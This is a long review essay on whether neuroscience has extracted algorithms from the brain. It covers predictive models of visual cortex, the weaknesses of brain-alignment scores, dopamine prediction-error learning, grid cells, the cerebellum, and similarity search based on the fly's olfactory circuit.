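*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* distinguishes models that borrow their features from a network trained on another task, as Yamins's did, from models trained entirely on brain recordings. The digital twin in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* is the second kind. Its makers trained it on about 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching films, many of them action films, as Weiler explains in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The network has a core common to all the mice and smaller parts that adapt it to each animal.

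The trained core made it much quicker to model a new mouse. When recordings from that mouse were limited, a model built on the shared core predicted its neurons' responses better than a model trained on that mouse alone. The twin was trained only on natural films, but it also predicted responses to still images, noise patterns and moving dots. Most alignment scores come from test images of the same kind as the fitting images, so they provide little evidence of whether a model would still predict responses to a different kind of stimulus.

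Researchers can also use a digital twin to run experiments that would take far too long on a mouse, then use the results to decide what to show real mice. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a predictive model to find sets of images that all strongly excited the same V1 cell but looked as different from one another as possible. Many receptive fields had two parts. The cell needed a particular pattern at a particular place in one part, and a certain texture in the other, where the texture could shift without affecting the response. Recordings from mice confirmed that the images strongly excited the cells, and the same arrangement appeared in a digital twin of the MICrONS mouse.

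Such a cell behaves like a simple cell in one part of its receptive field and a complex cell in the other. It might help to detect the border between an object and a background with a different texture. Researchers didn't need to know this to build the predictive model, but it would have been very hard to discover without the model, because they can show a living mouse only a small number of images in a session.

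### How much of V1 the models account for

In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to estimate how much of V1 neuroscientists understood, in a paper called *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* Their estimate is a product of two fractions:

share understood = share of cells that experimenters have sampled × share of those cells' responses that models explain

Olshausen and Field estimated that studies had characterized about 40% of the cell population in V1, the primary visual cortex. Electrodes tend to pick up large, active cells, and experimenters tended to pass over cells that did not respond to bars or stripes. They thought that standard models explained perhaps 30 to 40% of a cell's response to natural scenes. Multiplying the two fractions gives 12 to 16%, which left about 85% of what V1 does unexplained.

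The fractions are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that models explain nothing about unsampled cells. It is also unclear how much of the variation a port would need to reproduce. Some of it may reflect attention, feedback or the animal's alertness, and a program might find edges well enough without it. Still, the estimate is a useful correction to the idea that Hubel and Wiesel fully explained the visual cortex.

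Deep networks have improved the second fraction less than one might expect. In 2019 Santiago Cadena and colleagues used them to predict the responses of 166 V1 neurons in macaques to natural images and textures. A network trained to label photographs explained about half of the explainable variation, and so did one trained on the recordings. A large bank of Gabor filters and energy units, the formulas for simple and complex cells, explained about 45%. Formulas that fit on a few lines therefore predicted the responses nearly as well as deep networks did, and both approaches left about half of the explainable variation unexplained.

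Yamins and colleagues found a much wider gap between the opaque models and the readable ones in V4 and IT. The doubt about whether prediction amounts to understanding therefore applies mainly to these later areas.

### Why a high score can mislead

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that when a network predicts the brain's responses to a set of photographs well, this doesn't show which features of the photographs produced the good predictions. In everyday pictures, shape, texture, colour and background are correlated. If a network recognises cats by their fur and a brain recognises them by their outline, both will respond distinctively to cats, so the network's activity will predict the brain's.

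Only an experiment that separates the features can tell the two apart. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People called it a cat, while standard networks tended to classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues list many other psychological findings about vision that such networks fail to reproduce, including how people group parts into wholes and how they use the relations between an object's parts. They think modellers should try to explain the results of controlled experiments instead of competing for the best predictions.

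Defenders of alignment scores could reply that the networks were still improving, and that larger ones might come to share the brain's features. Gokce and colleagues tested whether scale helps by scoring more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings, which came from electrodes in macaques and from three ways of measuring activity in people's brains. In its simplest form, their formula for the alignment score S is:

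S = E − A × X^(−α)

X is the number of training images, the size of the network or the computation used in training. E is the level that the score approaches but never passes. A sets how far below E the score starts, and α sets how quickly it rises. If α were 0.5, halving the remaining distance to E would take four times as many images.

The scores levelled off on all eight sets of recordings. Enlarging the networks helped less than adding training images, and it stopped helping sooner. Design mattered when training was short, with CORnet-S, a network with loops inspired by the brain's, scoring well while vision transformers lagged. With more training, the transformers could overtake it. So a brain-like layout seems to substitute for data in matching the brain, as it once did in recognising objects.

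Further training on brain recordings raised most scores, with no clear sign of levelling off. Adding recordings to fit the linear map had the largest effect. The score therefore doesn't measure the network alone, because a better map raises it without changing the network.

The linear map can predict brain cells perfectly even when no unit in the network behaves like any of them. Suppose that one cell fires at rate a and another at rate b, and that one network unit outputs a + b and another a − b. Half the sum of the two outputs is a, and half the difference is b, so the map predicts both cells exactly. This would not matter if only the information in the whole population counted. But if the brain's cells favour particular axes, as face cells seem to, the way individual cells divide up the information is part of the code, and the score ignores it.

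In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) compared networks trained on photographs with brain scans of four people. By the usual measures, the networks resembled three visual pathways about equally, although one serves object recognition, another guides action and the third handles movement and social scenes. The team then used a measure sensitive to axes, which breaks the activity into a few components and checks whether the same images excite the same component in the brain and in the network. By this measure, the networks still resembled the object pathway but resembled the other two much less.

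Very different networks can also reach the same score. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The best networks included one trained to predict missing parts of videos, one trained to match pictures with captions, and one trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. With the linear map, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual area.

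Höfling and colleagues then looked at how brain areas relate to each other. Activity in one person's V4 predicts some areas of another person's brain better than others, and this profile is much the same whichever people are compared. A network layer that resembles V4 should have the same profile. Even top-ranked networks often lacked it, and networks with equivalent scores for an area differed sharply in how closely they matched that area's profile. The team concludes that a high score may be enough for a tool that predicts brain activity, but that the claim that a network computes as the brain does needs stronger evidence.

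A network may not need training to predict brain activity well. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) compared trained networks with copies whose weights were random, using scans of eight people looking at 515 photographs and concentrating on areas V1 to V4. In some cases the two predicted brain activity about equally well but captured different components of it. Only a few components repeated reliably when a photograph was shown again, and the top three accounted for 89% of the weight in the team's measure. An average over all the components can easily hide which ones a model has missed.

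This suggests that ranking networks by their scores might pick the wrong one. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this by simulating experiments in which they knew which network was correct. They first fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then replaced the human answers with those of one network at a time, adding enough randomness to make its answers as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch.

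The network that produced the answers should always have ranked first, but it did so in less than 80% of simulations, even with millions of judgements to learn from, and the errors consistently favoured certain networks. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method is informative. A real experiment is harder because the true mechanism is almost certainly not among the candidates. The study used judgements instead of neural recordings. Recordings might give better or worse results, but the flexible linear step is much the same.

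A network that scores well on one task may not score well on another. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared the Brain-Scores of 12 convolutional networks with how well each network's features sorted 5,640 pictures into the 47 kinds of texture that people distinguish, such as "striped" or "woven". The correlation was −0.13, which gives no sign that networks with higher Brain-Scores sorted textures more as people do. With only 12 networks, however, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

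These studies don't invalidate the experiments on V4. Bashivan's team chose images that the monkeys had never seen and predicted how V4 would respond, and a network that matched V4 only by coincidence would probably have failed. But a high average score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a network and the brain share an algorithm.

### The debate between Brunton and Mineault

Several teams are now spending tens of millions of dollars on networks trained on huge amounts of brain data, hoping that these will keep improving as language models did, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models this year. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes Meta's model, which was trained on more than 1,000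 hours of brain scans from 720 people. It predicts brain responses to new videos, sounds and language, even in people it was not trained on.

On 11 November 2026 the *Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether such models will help explain the brain, and whether an explanation must include the body. They planned to continue it in person four days later, at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. Both had already written about virtual flies that look lifelike but prove little.

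Zador (2026), in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, thinks AI is separating prediction from explanation, and argues that this is worrying. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that did both for the spike of a neuron. The equations used four variables to predict the spike's shape, and explained it by sodium rushing into the cell and potassium then flowing out more slowly. A theory like this is short enough for a person to run in their head, unlike a network with millions of weights. For a thousand years, astronomers used epicycles, circles upon circles, to predict where the planets would appear without explaining why. Similarly, the simulator that Jonas and Kording used predicts the behavior of every transistor in a chip without explaining how the processor works.

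Optimists point out that different samples of neurons from the same area show similar patterns of collective activity, and that these patterns are alike across individuals and related tasks. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that this is why one network can learn from many brains at once. If so, the network has learned something that brains have in common, which researchers can then study. The essay also says that such models might still turn out to be only very good predictors.

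The record so far partly supports the optimists. Cowley's small networks and the two-part receptive fields in mice are both explanations that came from opaque predictive models. To get them, researchers had to compress the model or search it for a particular kind of pattern, then return to experiments on the animals. A larger model would improve predictions but would not add understanding unless researchers also analysed it.

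The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with the bodies they control, so a model of a brain on its own leaves out much of what shaped it. The mouse twin already takes the animal's running speed, eye position and pupil size as inputs, because these affect how cells in the visual cortex respond. How much the body matters probably depends on the function. It seems to add little when an animal identifies a picture shown for a tenth of a second, since the animal has no time to move. It matters more for the dorsal stream, whose signals help to guide the hand. Networks trained on still photographs match that stream less well on Marvi's stricter measure.

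### What a port of V4 would need

Whether a port requires understanding depends on its purpose. If the aim is a component that responds to pictures as one monkey's V4 does, it is enough to match V4's responses without explaining how V4 works. The models that Bashivan and Cowley fitted are early versions of such a component. They are reliable only for the kinds of input they have been tested on, as the drop in accuracy on synthetic images showed.

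An engineer who wants to improve the component needs to know which of its steps matter. Otherwise it is hard to leave out the rest, adapt the method to sound or touch, or predict where it will fail. Fitted models also reproduce V4 only as it was when recorded. They leave out the rule by which it learned, which may be the most valuable part.

The difference between understanding the visual cortex and predicting it matters most when people cite vision as a precedent for the rest of the brain. Fitting a network to recordings works well in the visual cortex partly because experimenters know exactly which image reached the eye and can show thousands of images. Nobody can give a brain thousands of precisely controlled inputs to its planning or sense of humour. Identifying the visual cortex's algorithm would suggest that the algorithms for other mental functions can be found too, but if researchers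 have mostly fitted networks to data, their success suggests only that fitting works where the inputs are known and recordings are plentiful.

The present evidence suggests that the commenter who was gloomy about V4 was too pessimistic about individual cells but roughly right about the area as a whole. Neuroscientists have readable formulas for much of what they can predict in V1, a readable last step for face cells in IT, and small models of V4 cells that they have begun to analyze. They also have networks that predict the results of the processing that connects these stages, but it is unclear whether the networks go through the same steps as the brain.

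### Experiments that could settle the question

The quickest way to choose between rival models is to test them on images they disagree about. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. Nearly every model and every person reads an ordinary 3 correctly, so such digits can't show which model works as people do. Kriegeskorte's group therefore generates an image that one model reads as a 3 and another as a 7, and asks people what they see.

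Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte tried this in 2020 with digits and small photographs. Models that had learned what the images in each category look like predicted people's judgements better than models that had learned only to tell the categories apart, though none predicted them fully. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of recent work of this kind. For V4, researchers could use the same method to compare Cowley's small networks with large ones that score equally well on photographs. If the small networks kept doing better on images designed to make the two kinds disagree, their simple steps would be a serious candidate for what the cells do.

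Interventions would test whether the steps inside a model correspond to steps in the brain. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) proposes studying AI models as biologists study laboratory animals, by changing parts of them and observing the effects. If some of a network's units correspond to a group of V4 cells, removing the units should cause the same mistakes as silencing the cells. Two networks with the same alignment score could easily differ on this test.

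A stricter test would give the model the brain's own signals as input. Most models of V4 start from the pixels of an image, so they can predict V4 responses without any stage that resembles V1 or V2. Researchers could instead record from V2 and V4 at the same time and test whether a proposed V4 algorithm can calculate the V4 responses from the V2 activity alone. If its output also predicted the responses that follow in IT, including those to hard pictures that depend on feedback, the algorithm would be a port of V4's step in visual processing and not only of the end result.

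None of these experiments would show how V4 cells acquire their responses. To explain that, a model would have to start untrained, receive roughly the visual experience of a young animal, and develop the same kinds of cells. Animals raised with unusual visual experience provide the most demanding test. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that macaques raised without seeing faces did not develop face patches. A proposed learning rule should predict both that result and what the same area of cortex would respond to instead.

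## Algorithms proposed for other parts of the brain

Outside the visual system, the algorithm that neuroscientists have tested most is a learning rule involving dopamine, a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain release when an animal gets something it wants. Neuroscientists also have well-developed proposals for how rats keep track of where they are, how the cerebellum corrects movements and how flies sort smells. Each algorithm can be written as a short program, and engineers have found some use for all of them. In most cases, though, engineers had the method, or a similar one, before neuroscientists recognised it in the brain.

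### Dopamine as a prediction error

Temporal-difference learning is a way for a program to learn which situations lead to reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the early 1980s, drawing on psychologists' data about how animals learn. The program makes a new prediction at each moment and adjusts the previous one towards it, without waiting for the final outcome.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, give the prediction error δ at time t as:

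δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at that moment, and V(t) is the predicted total of all rewards from then on. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In its simplest form, the program then corrects each prediction by a fraction α of the error:

new V(t) = V(t) + α × δ(t)

Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. Step 1 is the moment before the light, step 2 is the light and step 3 is the juice. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. The light comes at unpredictable times, so V(1) stays at 0.

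| Trial | V(2) | V(3) | δ(1), as the light comes on | δ(2), between light and juice | δ(3), at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Then, without juice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the second trial, for example, δ(2) = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so V(2) rises from 0 to 0.25. Over many trials, the error moves from the juice back to the light.

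Schultz and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from monkeys learning to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, they fired below their normal rate at the moment it was due, more than a second after the light.

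The rule also explains a finding called blocking. A rat that already knows a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer causes an error. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the reward arrived, in effect supplying the missing error, and the rats did learn about the second signal. This is strong evidence that dopamine helps cause learning.

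Temporal-difference learning, however, was not worked out from neurons, so it would be wrong to call it a port. A program that used it was already playing backgammon at close to the level of the best human players before 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea from experiments on animal behaviour to computer science and only then to neuroscience. Psychology therefore deserves some of the credit, but its data came from animals' behaviour, not from recordings of their brains.

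Much the same happened with a later refinement, distributional temporal-difference learning, which AI researchers introduced in 2017. In the ordinary version, V is an average. In the distributional version, many predictors learn in parallel, each with its own weighting of good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor that learns equally from both kinds of surprise settles at 5. One that learns three times as much from good surprises settles at 7.5, because three times the good surprise of 2.5 equals the bad surprise of 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, their predictions represent the whole range of possible rewards.

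Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested whether dopamine neurons differ in their reward predictions by giving mice drops of liquid of seven different sizes. A drop of 5 microlitres raised the firing of 13 of 40 cells and lowered that of 10, whereas cells sharing one prediction should agree on whether a drop was better or worse than expected. The cells that responded more strongly to better-than-expected drops also had higher reward predictions, as the theory implies. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar cells with high and low reward predictions in a region at the front of the brain.

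The distributional method can at least double the performance of some AI systems, but those systems used it before anyone looked for it in mice. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson say that finding it in the brain gives them "increased confidence that AI research is on the right track". This is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than a new algorithm would bring.

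### A rival account of dopamine

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, think that animals learn by looking backwards. When a reward arrives, the animal checks its memory for what came before. It stores how often the reward follows a given cue as a share of all rewards, and can turn this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

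In a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn its cause. The animal learns how often a cue came before a reward, and uses that to predict how often the reward will follow the cue. For example, if a bell rings 100 times an hour and food comes 10 times, always after a bell, then the bell came before the food 100% of the time. Food is a tenth as common as the bell, so the model predicts a 10% chance of food after each ring.

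The two theories usually predict similar dopamine signals, so the team designed eleven tests to distinguish them. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should be the most surprising, so if dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should start high and then fall slightly. Instead, it rose in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. The team also did not see the signal move gradually from the reward back to the cue, as it does in the table above. However, Ryunosuke Amo, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues reported such a shift in other mice the same year.

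Uchida's laboratory then tested ANCCR directly. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that water followed a certain odour 75% of the time. They then gave the mice extra water at other times, either without warning or after a different odour. Either way, the first odour came before a smaller share of the rewards, so a backward-looking learner should treat the two cases alike. But the mice licked less in response to the first odour only when the extra water came without warning, and their dopamine response to that odour also fell more in that case.

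Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the animal also predicts rewards during the gaps between trials. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement over waiting. If another odour announces the extra water, that odour gets most of the credit. A model that makes no predictions during the gaps gets this wrong. The theory's success therefore depends on the modeller's assumptions about how the animal divides up time, which Schultz and colleagues admitted in 1997 was almost completely unknown.

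Two papers from 2026 again support the backward-looking account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The mice needed 94 trials to learn when trials were about a minute apart and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups took about an hour and a half. The learning rate α is a free parameter in standard temporal-difference models, which don't predict this result.

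Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Mice stop responding to a cue that no longer leads to reward, but they relearn the link within a few trials once the rewards return. When the team also rewarded the mice after a different cue, the mice relearned the first link as slowly as they had originally learned it. Suppressing dopamine during those other rewards protected the memory. This fits a learner that updates its memory of causes only when a reward arrives. But all the work described here that supports ANCCR comes from one laboratory, and Qian's result still counts against it.

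Dopamine also reflects more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues that had never led to a reward. Almost thirty years of research have shown that the activity of many dopamine neurons is much like a prediction error in simple tasks, but not which algorithm produces it.

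Temporal-difference learning works in computers whether or not brains use it. The relation that Burke and colleagues found may be more useful to engineers, because it came from animals and isn't a standard part of AI. A program could learn more from a reward the more time had passed since the last one. This might help an agent that rarely succeeds, though a rule that works for a mouse could easily be useless to a program that practises millions of games.

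### Maps in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. In 2005 May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues found another type, grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, the hippocampus's main link to the rest of the cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, which lie at the corners of equilateral triangles that tile the floor. Grid cells come in groups that differ in the spacing of this pattern.

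Together, the groups could record a position the way remainders identify a number. In a corridor, one group's pattern might repeat every 3 metres and another's every 5. At 7 metres, the first group is 1 metre into its cycle and the second is 2 metres in. No other whole number of metres from 0 to 14 gives that combination. If the rat walks 4 metres further, both groups advance by 4 metres, starting over whenever they complete a cycle. That puts them at 2 and 1, the combination for 11 metres. The rat can therefore keep track of its position in the dark from its own movements. Ila Fiete and colleagues proposed this kind of code in 2008. Real grid cells have less convenient spacings, and it is uncertain whether the rest of the brain reads them this way.

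The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which James Whittington, Timothy Behrens and colleagues published in 2020, extends the idea beyond space. Someone who knows how families work can tell that Ann's mother's brother is Ann's uncle, even in a family they have just met. The program learns such structures by moving through many networks of connected items and predicting which item comes next. One part, representing the entorhinal cortex, tracks the program's position in the structure, and another, representing the hippocampus, stores what it found at each position. In a new family or room, the program can reuse the structure and only has to memorise the particulars.

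After training, some of the model's units behaved like grid cells and others like place cells. When a rat enters a new enclosure, its place cells start firing in different spots. The model predicted that each cell's new spot would tend to be one where the same grid cells are active as before. Existing recordings supported this, although most researchers had thought the new spots were random.

The program's memory turned out to be closely related to the attention in a transformer. Each memory is a list of numbers, p. To store it, the program strengthens the connections between units that are active together, which adds the product of p with itself to a table of connection strengths, M. To recall something, it multiplies the table by a partial reminder, q:

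M = Σᵢ pᵢpᵢᵀ, so Mq = Σᵢ (pᵢ · q) pᵢ

Each memory comes back in proportion to how well it matches the reminder. Attention works similarly, but uses an exponential to give the best matches more weight. Whittington, Joseph Warren and Behrens showed in 2021 that a transformer could replace the memory in their machine if it used positions as its queries and keys, and what it had found at those positions as its values. It also had to work out the positions from its movements, whereas a typical transformer is given them. The new version learned much better than the original and still developed units like grid and place cells.

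Engineers looking for a better way to translate text arrived at something strikingly similar to a model of the hippocampus, but the similarity is between two models and covers only how they retrieve memories. An ordinary transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier input, while a brain has to fit its memories into a limited set of synapses. Grid-like units are also weaker evidence than they look. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Fiete trained thousands of other networks to track their position. Nearly all learned the task, but few developed grid cells unless the researchers made particular choices about the output the network had to produce. They did not test the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, but the same doubt applies to any model whose designers knew what result they wanted.

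Researchers have built working navigation programs based on these cells. RatSLAM, which Michael Milford and Gordon Wyeth modelled on the rat hippocampus, mapped a suburb of Brisbane in 2008 from 66 kilometres of driving with a single cheap camera. In 2018 a DeepMind team trained an agent with grid-like units to find its way through virtual mazes, and it took shortcuts it had never practised. Neither project needed an exact account of how rats navigate, so both are closer to loose inspiration than to algorithm-level emulation.

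### The cerebellum as an error corrector

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, and its wiring is unusually regular. Signals about the situation spread out over a vast number of tiny granule cells. Each Purkinje cell, which is much larger, receives more than 100,000 inputs from granule cells and one very strong input, called a climbing fibre, from elsewhere in the brain.

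David Marr proposed in 1969, before his work on vision, that the climbing fibre acts as a teacher. James Albus published a similar theory in 1971, but had the teacher weaken connections where Marr had it strengthen them. Masao Ito and colleagues found such weakening in experiments in 1982. In its simplest form, the rule for each connection strength wᵢ is:

change in wᵢ = −η × xᵢ × e

Here xᵢ is how active that input has just been, e is the error signal from the climbing fibre and η sets the speed of learning.

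The standard test is to play a tone and, a few hundred milliseconds later, blow a puff of air at an animal's eye. After enough repetitions, the animal closes its eye just before the puff. In the theory, different granule cells become active at different times after the tone. The puff triggers the climbing fibre, which weakens the Purkinje cell's inputs from the granule cells that were active just before the puff. Purkinje cells normally hold the movement back, so when their input drops at that time on later trials, they pause and the eyelid closes.

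Researchers have replaced this circuit with a program. Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, anaesthetised a rat, which stops the circuit from working, and connected a computer model of the circuit to the brain. The rat learned to blink after the tone, kept the response, and lost it when the puffs stopped. *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* describes a version in which the model ran on a chip, which triggered blinks by stimulating the brain electrically. Anaesthetised animals don't produce learned blinks by themselves, so the responses must have depended on the chip.

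This is probably the clearest case of algorithm-level emulation outside the senses. The program does the same job as the circuit, uses steps that came from a theory of the circuit, and works in its place. But the job is very small, since the rat learns only when to make one movement after one signal.

Success in the rat doesn't prove the theory right either, because a chip can time a blink correctly, and be useful, without following the same steps as the brain. In 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues tested mutant mice whose Purkinje cells lacked the weakening that Ito had found, and the mice learned to blink normally. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues trained Purkinje cells by stimulating their inputs directly, all with the same timing. The cells still learned to pause at the right moment, so some of the timing seems to happen inside the cell, by a mechanism the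 theory doesn't include.

Albus turned his version into a program for controlling robot arms in 1975. The program, called CMAC, spreads each input over many overlapping detectors and adjusts their weights after every error. Other engineers used it for decades, and Sutton combined it with temporal-difference learning in the 1990s. Its learning rule closely resembles an earlier one that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced for artificial neurons in 1960. The main idea that came from the cerebellum was to spread a few inputs over a very large number of cells, so that what the program learns in one situation partly carries over to similar ones and does not interfere with different ones.

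### Smell in the fly as a way to find similar items

The fruit fly's brain similarly spreads the signal for a smell across many neurons. About 50 types of neuron carry the signal to roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six of the types, apparently chosen roughly at random. A single large neuron then inhibits all the Kenyon cells, so that only the most active 5% keep firing. Those cells form the smell's tag, and the fly learns whether to approach or avoid the smell by changing the connections from them.

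In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha recognised this as a solution to the common computing problem of finding the items in a collection most like a given one without comparing it with every item. Programs often do this with locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each item a short tag so that similar items usually get similar tags.

For example, in a toy model of the fly with four inputs and six Kenyon cells, each cell adds up a different pair of inputs, and only the two most active cells keep firing.

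| Smell | Inputs 1 to 4 | Cell 1+2 | Cell 1+3 | Cell 1+4 | Cell 2+3 | Cell 2+4 | Cell 3+4 | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 0, 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1+2 and 1+4 |
| B | 4, 2, 0, 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1+2 and 1+4 |
| C | 0, 2, 5, 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2+3 and 3+4 |

Smells A and B are alike and get the same tag, while C gets a completely different one. A fly given an electric shock while smelling A would learn to avoid B too, but not C.

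The usual computer method instead mixed all the inputs with random weights and produced fewer numbers than it started with. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two methods on standard collections of images and word data. In searches among handwritten digits, the fly's method raised average precision from 16% to about 45% with the shortest tags, and by less with longer ones. Each of the fly's sums also took about a twentieth of the arithmetic, because it used only a tenth of the inputs and needed no multiplication.

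Of the four cases, this one comes closest to what supporters of porting hope for. Researchers described the steps of a circuit that neuroscientists had already mapped, and the resulting program beat a standard method. They had to know about locality-sensitive hashing to see what the circuit was good for, which supports Byrnes's advice to start from function.

The fly's method beat the basic form of hashing, but many of today's large search systems use other techniques, such as following links between neighbouring items. In 2020 Chaitanya Ryali, John Hopfield, Dmitry Krotov and colleagues kept the fly's layout but let the connections adapt to the data instead of leaving them random, and searches became considerably more accurate. In 2022 Zhihao Zheng and colleagues reported that the fly's own wiring is not entirely random, since some Kenyon cells preferentially combine inputs that respond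 to food smells. The published algorithm therefore probably leaves out something useful to flies.

### Planning, reasoning and language

None of these four algorithms explains how people plan a journey, follow an argument or understand a sentence. For those functions, neuroscientists know much more about where activity occurs and what it represents than about the steps that produce it.

In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that just before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in quick sequences that often traced a path from its current position to the goal. This is some of the most suggestive evidence on planning, because the rat seems to be considering a route. But the recordings don't show how the brain generates possible routes, compares them or decides when to stop planning.

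Yang Xie and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were remembering several locations in order. They reported in 2022 that the cells' activity represented each position in the sequence in its own set of dimensions, so a decoder could read out the first location without interference from the second. Like the code for faces, this is a representation and not yet an algorithm. The harder question is how the brain would use such a sequence to solve a problem.

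Language relies on a fairly distinct network of brain areas, usually on the left side. This network responds strongly to sentences but little to arithmetic or computer code, and people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can sometimes still reason well. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the best language models could predict nearly all the explainable variation in some recordings of this network. However, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues warned in 2024 that a common way of dividing the data inflates such scores. With that method, a feature encoding only how close in time the recordings were made predicted brain activity better than the language models did. High scores are even more doubtful here than in vision.

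Nobody has extracted a comparable algorithm for these functions, for several reasons. In all four of the better cases, researchers could say what the circuit was for. As in vision, they could also control its inputs and record from the relevant cells in animals. No animal has human language, and recordings from single cells in people come mainly from patients, at sites that doctors choose for medical reasons. Monkeys can learn tasks that require reasoning, but often only after months of training, which may produce a method peculiar to that task. Cells in the prefrontal cortex also tend to respond to combinations of things, which makes them harder to describe than an edge detector. For example, a cell may respond to a particular picture only when it comes second in a particular task.

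Regular wiring helped researchers propose algorithms for the cerebellum and the fly brain, where one small circuit repeats many times. The cortex's wiring looks fairly regular too, but researchers disagree about whether that means it runs a single algorithm. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Ghani in *On intelligence* (2017) that it might be premature to imitate the brain's algorithms when so much about the brain was unknown. That still seems right for reasoning and language.

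### Searching for algorithms with AI

Psychologists have long tried to infer the steps of thinking from behaviour alone, by writing programs that make the same choices as people. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues explained people's moves in a board game with a program that looks several moves ahead, and found that experts looked further ahead than beginners. Writing such models by hand is slow, and researchers tend to try only the ideas they already have.

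AI can now do much of this work. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes the usual method. A language model writes candidate programs, and a computer fits each one to the recorded choices of people or animals. The model then tries to improve on the best candidates. In 2025 Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues applied this method to people, rats and fruit flies choosing between options with uncertain rewards. The resulting programs predicted the choices better than the best models scientists had written.

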